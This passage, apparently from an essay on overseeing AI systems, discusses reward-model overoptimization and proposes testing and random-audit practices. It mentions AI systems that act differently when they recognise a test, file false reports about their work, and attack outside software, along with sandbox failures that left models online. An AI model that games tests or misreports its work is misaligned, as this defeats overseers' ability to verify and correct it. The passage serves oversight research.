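where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and equals the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β).

For the best of 100 answers, d is about 1.90, and for the best of 1,000 it is about 2.43. So if the peak came at 100 answers, choosing from 1,000 would still keep 92% of the peak improvement. The decline is gradual, just as the disappointment Smith and Winkler describe grows slowly with the number of options. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score that optimization could reach.

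Later work tried the uncertainty penalties of the commitment rules described earlier. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and used either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods greatly reduced overoptimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles still fail when all the models make the same mistake, because there is then no disagreement to penalize.

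This evidence supports the first half of the argument, that searching against a learned predictor selects for its errors, but not the second half, about the follower's reaction. A reward model predicts how a judge will rate a finished answer, and the judge does not change standards in response to the answer the optimizer picks. An overseer's behavior model predicts what an AI system will do under a rule, and the system may act differently because of that rule. The smooth curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured therefore does not establish that failures will rise gradually when an overseer tunes a rule too far.

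### Making use of cheap tests

Unlike the park service, the overseer can run the system thousands of times from the same starting point under the exact rule it plans to adopt, without harming anyone if the test environment is secure. A ranger would need 800 park-seasons per commitment to detect a small difference, whereas the overseer would need 800 episodes, which may take a few hours. The overseer also rarely has to extrapolate from old rules to new ones, which caused the worst errors in the security games. But developers update AI systems often, and a test may not resemble real use closely enough for the system to behave the same way in both.

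These considerations suggest some practices for choosing a rule:

- Use a behavior model, an earlier version or a simulated agent only to shorten the list of candidates. Choose among those by testing the actual system, with the instructions, tools and length of task that it will have in use.
- Record how many rules the search tried, and keep a separate set of episodes for the final rule. If that rule fails and the overseer uses the result to pick another, the second rule needs new episodes.
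- Start some tests in the middle of long tasks, with summaries from real work, because models behaved very differently in the replay and in the exercises that began earlier.
- Run the same tests with and without a line stating that they are tests. A large difference means that the results depend on what the system believes about the situation. A small difference is less informative, because the system may have recognized the test without being told.
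- Treat a system's statement that it would break a rule as a warning. Do not relax a rule because the system describes the forbidden action as wrong.
- Repeat the final test after every update, and keep the old version in service until the new one passes.

The audits then provide evidence that no test can, because they cover real tasks and the system has no test to recognize. If the overseer picks the reports at random after the work is finished, the system also can't tell which tasks the overseer will check. Suppose the overseer in the example wrongly chose the 5% rate, and the system completes 20,000 tasks a week. The overseer audits 1,000 reports and finds about 40 false ones, when the tolerance allows 20. Chance alone would move that count by only about six in a typical week, so the overseer discovers the mistake almost at once.

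This safeguard works only if the auditors notice the failures. If they catch half of the false reports, a true rate of 4% will look like about 2%. An overseer can estimate the share they miss by slipping known false reports into the audits.

An overseer can wait for audit results to catch a false report about working code, but not to catch an attack on a stranger's software. Where one failure could do serious harm, the overseer can choose rules that depend less on predicting the system's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend building test environments in which a model could not cause harm even if it tried, and UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Such limits can also fail. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected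 it to the open internet. An overseer who relies on a technical limit therefore has to test it by attempting the forbidden connection before the AI system can.
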